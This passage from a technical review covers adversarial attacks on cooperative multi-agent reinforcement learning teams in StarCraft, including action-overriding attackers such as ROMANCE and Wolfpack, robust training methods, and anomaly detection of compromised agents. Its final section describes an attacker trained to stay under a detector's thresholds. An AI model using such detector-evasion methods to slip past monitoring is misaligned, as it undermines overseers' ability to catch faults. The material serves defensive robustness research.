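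An evaluation should attack each agent in turn and report both the average and the worst result. It should also include battles in which the victim stands idle. Suppose a team wins 95 per cent of its battles normally, 60 per cent with one unit idle and 20 per cent with that unit under attack. Losing the unit's help accounts for 35 points of the drop, and its hostile behaviour accounts for another 40. When a unit is idle, the win rates of VDN and QMIX teams should fall less than those of independent learners if training with these methods leads agents to compensate for one another, and more if it makes them dependent on one another. Running the same test on SMACv2 would show whether a robust team still uses its observations.

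The number of training runs matters more than the number of battles. If win rates under attack vary by about 10 points between runs of the same method, ten runs per method leave a standard error of about 4.5 points on the difference between two methods. Playing thousands of extra battles with the same teams would not reduce it. Ten runs of each of the three methods, both with and without shared weights, produce 60 teams. Each team has five possible victims on 2s3z, so the comparison requires training 300 attackers.

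## Training teams to withstand attacked agents

Training can make an agent's network harder to fool with false observations, but this doesn't help when an attacker replaces the agent's actions. The agent's teammates then have to cope with the failure, or at least notice it. The studies below tested both kinds of defence on QMIX and sometimes on VDN, but never on independent Q-learners.

### Four methods from single-agent learning

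In *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023), Guo, Liu and colleagues applied four defences from single-agent reinforcement learning to QMIX. All four assume that the attacker changes observations only slightly, by up to 0.2 per feature on three small maps and 0.05 on 2s3z. The attacker alters every agent's observations at every step, not just one victim's.

- FGSM training alters each observation with the fast gradient sign method. The team acts on the altered observations, and QMIX learns from the results.
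- Policy regularisation adds a penalty to QMIX's loss. The penalty shrinks as the agent's preferred action pulls ahead of the others under the worst false observation, and stops shrinking once the lead reaches 10.
- ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains a second network, here with MAPPO, to output the false observations directly. This network earns the negative of the team's reward, and the two sides take turns to learn.
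- PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) divides the adversary's work, much as Lin and colleagues did. A "director", here a second QMIX team that earns the negative of the first team's reward, picks harmful actions. FGSM then computes false observations to provoke them.

The table gives win rates in per cent on two of the four maps.

| Map | Training | No attack | FGSM | ATLA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
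| 3m | Ordinary QMIX | 98 | 0 | 81 | 0 |
| 3m | FGSM | 92 | 97 | 97 | 77 |
| 3m | Regularisation | 34 | 97 | 94 | 82 |
| 3m | ATLA | 90 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3m | PA-AD | 100 | 97 | 90 | 97 |
| 2s3z | Ordinary QMIX | 100 | 5 | 90 | 2 |
| 2s3z | FGSM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| 2s3z | Regularisation | 98 | 95 | 98 | 95 |
| 2s3z | ATLA | 100 | 3 | 100 | 13 |
| 2s3z | PA-AD | 100 | 95 | 100 | 97 |

Training against PA-AD gave the most consistent results, with win rates of at least 90 per cent on all four maps, with or without an attack. FGSM training is much simpler and did nearly as well, except against PA-AD. ATLA was a weak attack on three of the maps, where ordinary teams still won 74 to 90 per cent of their battles. On the fourth, with two Marines against one Zealot, it cut their win rate from 100 per cent to zero. Training against ATLA gave almost no protection against FGSM or PA-AD on any map.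 Guo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of values ATLA's network has to output, and report that its training was unstable. The same problem probably limited Zhou and Liu's attacker that output observations directly.

The robust teams trained for 405,000 steps and the ordinary ones for 205,000. The extra training is unlikely to explain the gap, because the ordinary teams already won nearly every battle when there was no adversarial attack.

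The regularised team on 3m won 97 per cent of its battles under FGSM and only 34 per cent without an attack. It had trained on observations altered by FGSM, so it had probably adapted to them and lost the ability to use clean ones. Similarly, the ATLA-trained team on the two-Marine map won every battle under the ATLA attack and 53 per cent without it. This matters if the attacker targets only one agent, because the others still receive clean observations. Including some unattacked episodes in training might prevent the problem.

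A required lead of 10 also has no fixed meaning in QMIX, because training can scale up an agent's utilities without making the agent harder to fool. VDN's sum doesn't allow this rescaling, so a lead of 10 would imply that taking the agent's second-best action loses the team half of the 20 points available in a battle, which is rarely true.

### Why a saboteur can't join the team's sum

A team needs to train with a hostile teammate to learn to cope with one. In VDN, adding this saboteur's utility to the team's sum fails because the game between them is zero-sum. Whenever the team earns r, the saboteur earns −r, so their combined reward is always 0.

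Suppose the loyal agents' utilities add up to 6 and the saboteur's is −6. In a better situation for the team, they are 9 and −9. Q_tot is 0 in both cases. A network that outputs zero for every action fits such data perfectly, so training can reduce the error to zero without any agent learning to prefer one action to another.

Training the whole sum on the team reward alone doesn't solve the problem. If the saboteur picks its highest-utility action, as the other agents do, it learns to help the team. It could pick its lowest-utility action instead, but in a sum the resulting loss is the same whatever its teammates do at that moment. The sum therefore can't represent an action that protects the team from the sabotage as it happens.

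RADAR uses a separate sum of agent values for each side. The next two defences, ROMANCE and WALL, exclude the attacker from the mixer and treat its interference as part of the environment.

### ROMANCE

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker that can override a limited number of actions per battle, for example eight on 2s3z. In its method, ROMANCE, the attacker always forces the victim to take its lowest-utility action, which in VDN and QMIX also gives the lowest Q_tot. The attacker only has to learn which agent to attack and when, based on the global state and the number of attacks left. This is an ordinary single-agent problem whose reward is the negative of the team's.

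A team trained against one attacker may learn to beat only that attacker. ROMANCE therefore keeps an archive of attackers and repeats four steps:

1. It selects several attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most damage.
2. These attackers train against the current team. One term in their loss favours attackers that choose different victims from each other, and another discourages them from using up their strikes too early.
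3. ROMANCE compares each new attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If they differ enough, it adds the new one, and otherwise it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, the oldest attacker drops out.
4. The team trains against the selected attackers with QMIX.

The team's loss has its usual form, but the joint value, unlike an ordinary one, accounts for future attacks. In the paper's formal model, the agent chooses an action and the environment may carry out a different one. If shooting earns 10 when it goes ahead and 2 when the attacker overrides it, which happens a quarter of the time, choosing to shoot is worth 8 on average. The estimated value from the next step onward includes later attacks in the same way.

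The next table shows published win rates averaged over six SMAC maps, with five training runs per map. RARL trains the team against one learned attacker. RAP trains it against a population of attackers but, unlike ROMANCE, does not select them for variety.

| Training | No attack | Random attack | Evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95.3 | 74.6 | 32.4 |
| Random attacks | 96.4 | 76.3 | 53.5 |
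| RARL | 87.4 | 69.4 | 57.7 |
| RAP | 93.7 | 80.0 | 69.7 |
| ROMANCE | 96.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 |

Without an attack, ROMANCE's average win rate was no lower than ordinary QMIX's, though on 8m it was about four points lower. RARL's average was about eight points lower than QMIX's.

The evolved attackers came from separate runs of ROMANCE's own method. The ROMANCE team had not trained against these attackers, but it had trained against similar ones, which gave it an advantage over the other teams. Its lead over ordinary QMIX was 51 points against the evolved attackers and 9 points against random attacks, which are less closely related to its training. The lead was smaller partly because random attacks do less harm.

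The protection also extended to attacks with more strikes than the team had trained against. On 2s3z, the team trained against eight strikes and won 41.5 per cent of its battles against 14, while ordinary QMIX won 2.8 per cent. But the victim acts normally between strikes, so this test is easier than one in which an agent stays hostile for the whole battle.

In replays on the map MMM, an attack drew one unit away from the fight. The ordinary team attacked without it and took heavy losses, while the ROMANCE team retreated and waited for it to return. When attacks stopped the medical unit from healing, healthy units moved forward to cover a wounded one. Yuan and colleagues also applied ROMANCE to VDN and QPLEX on 2s3z, and it greatly improved how both performed under attack.

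### The Wolfpack attack

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* argues that teams trained against single strikes learn to help the victim, so an attacker should strike the helpers next. The attack has three parts:

1. A transformer trained on recorded battles predicts how much Q_tot would fall if an attack began at each of the next 20 steps. The attack is more likely to begin where the predicted fall is large.
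2. The attacker picks one agent at random and forces the action that gives the lowest Q_tot.
3. For the next three steps, it does the same to a group of teammates that it expects to respond.

The attacker chooses this group by calculating how a gradient step on the drop in Q_tot caused by the initial strike would change each teammate's utilities. It picks the teammates whose preferences would change most.

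As written, this rule can't work for VDN. The teammates' utilities cancel out of the drop, leaving only the difference between two of the victim's own utilities, so the gradient for every teammate is zero. In QMIX, the gradient for a teammate is the change in that teammate's mixer slope, which is small when mixing is nearly linear. But in tests on 8m and MMM with QMIX, the rule did more damage than attacking the teammates nearest to the first victim. The published formula may leave out a detail of the implementation.

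### WALL, the defence built on Wolfpack

WALL trains a team under Wolfpack attacks. It starts from an ordinary team trained for one million steps, continues for three million more and leaves the usual loss unchanged. The paper tested it with QMIX, VDN and QPLEX. These are average win rates in per cent over six maps for the first two:

| Mixer | Training | No attack | Random attack | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
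|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Ordinary | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| QMIX | ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| QMIX | WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| VDN | Ordinary | 95.6 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 44.1 |
| VDN | ROMANCE | 96.6 | 85.3 | 90.3 | 57.9 |
| VDN | WALL | 99.2 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |

On average, WALL did not lower performance without attacks. It also did better than ROMANCE against the evolved attackers, even though only ROMANCE had trained against attackers of that type. This is better evidence of general protection than ROMANCE's results against those attackers.

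However, the attacks in this table don't override the same number of actions. The limit applies to the number of attacked steps, and Wolfpack can attack several agents in one step. On MMM, with the default of four follow-up victims, two Wolfpack attacks can override 2 × (1 + 3 × 4) = 26 actions, compared with eight for an evolved attacker.

On 3m and 3s_vs_3z, Wolfpack has only one follow-up victim, so it overrides as many actions as the evolved attackers do. Neither attack was consistently stronger against ordinary QMIX on these maps. On 3m, QMIX won 31 per cent of its battles under Wolfpack and 66.5 per cent under the evolved attackers, but on 3s_vs_3z it won 84.4 per cent under Wolfpack and 72.4 per cent under the evolved attackers. Much of Wolfpack's average advantage may therefore come from overriding more actions.

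WALL's success, too, may come partly from harder training rather than from the choice of victims. But training can be too hard. On 8m, a team trained with four follow-up victims was less robust than one trained with three, and too many Wolfpack attacks per battle also reduced robustness.

The paper also tested ERNIE, which penalises an agent's network if small changes in its observations cause large changes in its output. ERNIE helped only slightly when attackers overrode agents' actions. QMIX teams trained with it won 76.0 per cent of battles against evolved attackers and 50.5 per cent under Wolfpack. For VDN, the figures were 76.6 and 43.2 per cent, almost the same as without ERNIE. One would expect little benefit, since an attacker who replaces an agent's actions doesn't need to change the network's output.

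The results for ordinary teams are also a rare comparison of mixers under attacks on actions. Evolved attackers lowered the average win rate by 22 points for VDN, 29 for QMIX and 41 for QPLEX. Wolfpack lowered it by 52, 59 and 65 points. VDN lost less than QMIX under both attacks, whereas it usually lost more in Zhou and Liu's tests with false observations.

The difference between VDN and QMIX is weak evidence, though. The paper reports five training runs throughout, but nearly all of VDN's win rates under attack end in .0 or .5, as they would if each were the average of two runs of 100 battles. Results also vary between papers. Ordinary QMIX, facing eight strikes by evolved attackers on 2s3z, won 54 per cent of its battles in this paper and 26.7 per cent in the tests by Yuan and colleagues.

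QMIX is still often used to test this kind of training. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses WALL as a baseline alongside QMIX teams trained under FGSM and ATLA attacks.

### A worst-case version of IGM

In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) train teams for an environment that may differ from the one used in training, rather than against an attacker. They look for the joint action with the best worst-case value over a set of possible models of the environment after deployment.

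Ordinary IGM requires each agent's best action to be its part of the joint action with the highest value in one environment. The new condition, distributionally robust IGM (DrIGM), instead uses the joint action with the best worst-case value. *DFAC Framework* (2021) defines a different condition, "distributional IGM", which requires the averages of random returns to satisfy IGM.

It isn't enough for each agent to prepare for its own worst case. Suppose there are two possible models and VDN adds the utilities:

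| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 2, either action | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Team, if agent 1 plays A | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Team, if agent 1 plays B | 3 | 12 | 3 |

The team's worst case is Model 1, where A is a better choice for agent 1 than B. A does badly only in Model 2, where agent 2 contributes 10 points and the team does well anyway. But agent 1 would choose B if it considered only its own worst case.

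Qu and colleagues solve this by making all the agents use their utilities from the same model. To choose the model, they find the joint action with the best worst-case value for the team, then take the model in which that action does worst. In the example this is Model 1, so agent 1 correctly plays A. They prove that the resulting choices satisfy DrIGM for VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, assuming that every possible model has utilities that fit the mixer exactly. This is a strong assumption for tasks like the corner game.

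In training, the method changes only the target. One version allows the environment to replace the usual next outcome with an arbitrary one with probability ρ. If the worst outcome is a failed state worth 0, the target becomes

y = r + γ (1 − ρ) max Q_tot(next history, next joint action)

With a reward of 2, γ = 0.9, a next-step value of 10 and ρ = 0.1, the target falls from 11 to 10.1. Lowering γ to 0.81 in ordinary VDN or QMIX gives the same target, so this defence amounts to giving future rewards less weight.

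The other version uses total variation, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It moves a probability of up to ρ from the best next outcomes to the failed state. It needs an extra network to estimate the cut-off for the best outcomes.

Qu and colleagues trained agents to control heating and cooling in a simulated building, then changed the climate and season. The total-variation version raised the average normalised reward from 0.44 to 0.63 for VDN and from 0.48 to 0.52 for QMIX. Each average comes from five runs and has a standard error of about 0.05, so the QMIX gain could be noise.

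On the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z, they added random noise to the enemy positions that each agent observes. The discounting version improved both VDN and QMIX when ρ was small, but the benefit shrank as ρ grew and the teams became too cautious. They also report that robust training sometimes improved performance in the original environment.

None of these tests included a deliberate attacker. In principle, a hijacked agent is another change in how the environment responds to the team's choices. An attacker who overrides one agent on a random tenth of all steps fits the discounting version with ρ = 0.1, except that the method assumes the immediate reward is unaffected. An attacker in permanent control could require ρ = 1, which would remove all future rewards from the target.

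### Detecting a compromised teammate

Robust training doesn't teach a team to identify which agent has been compromised. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023), the agents monitor each other. After the team has finished training, each agent trains a recurrent network for every teammate, so a team of five needs 20 networks. Each network predicts the teammate's next action from the monitoring agent's own observations.

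At each step, the detector compares the probability p of the teammate's actual action with the probability of the most likely action:

z = log( p(actual action) / p(most likely action) )

If the predicted probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the most likely action scores 0 and the least likely scores log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. The detector averages these scores over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. With these probabilities, one least likely action and three most likely ones average −0.45. Dividing by the highest probability keeps a teammate's score from falling just because its actions are hard to predict.

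This method doesn't use utilities or a mixer, so it could also protect independent learners. It can detect false observations as well as replaced actions, if they make the victim act unusually.

Kazari and colleagues tested it on QMIX teams in two SMAC maps and a hunting game called Tag, and on an actor-critic team in a food-collecting game. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

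| Task | Replaced actions | False observations |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| MMM | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Food collecting | 0.979 | 0.873 |

On MMM, the detector took fewer than ten steps on average to find attacks that began at the first step, with almost no false alarms. It took up to about 20 steps to find attacks that began later. That may be too slow to save the team, since some battles last only about 30 steps.

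The near-perfect scores on SMAC may also depend on its fixed starting positions, which make normal behaviour easy to predict. SMACv2 would be a harder test.

### An attacker that knows the detector

Kazari and colleagues also trained an attacker that knows the predictions and thresholds. At each step its reward is

−r + Σ λ_i z_i

where r is the team reward, z_i is the score that teammate i's detector gives the forced action, and λ_i sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding that detector. With one detector and λ = 2, an action that costs the team 3 points and scores −1.79 is worth 3 − 3.58 = −0.58 to the attacker. A milder action that costs 1 point and scores −0.2 is worth 0.6, so the attacker prefers it.

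In SMAC and Tag, attackers that were harder to detect also did less damage. Kazari and colleagues prove that the best attack under a slightly looser limit on average suspicion does at least as much damage as any attack that stays within the detector's thresholds on average. The damage from that best attack is therefore an upper limit for all such attacks, but reinforcement learning may find a weaker attack, whose measured damage is not a guaranteed limit.

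The food-collecting game was an exception. There, an attacker that tried to hide did as much damage as one that didn't, yet was detected in only about 20 per cent of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for them to predict each other well, or that the task may depend on such precise coordination that a small deviation ruins it.

Detection also has to lead to a useful response. Kazari and colleagues suggest removing the victim or having its teammates change their policies, but they didn't test either. On 2s3z, removing the victim would leave four units against five. The predictors learn only from normal play, so healthy agents that react to the attack could look suspicious too. Removing them as well would weaken the team further.
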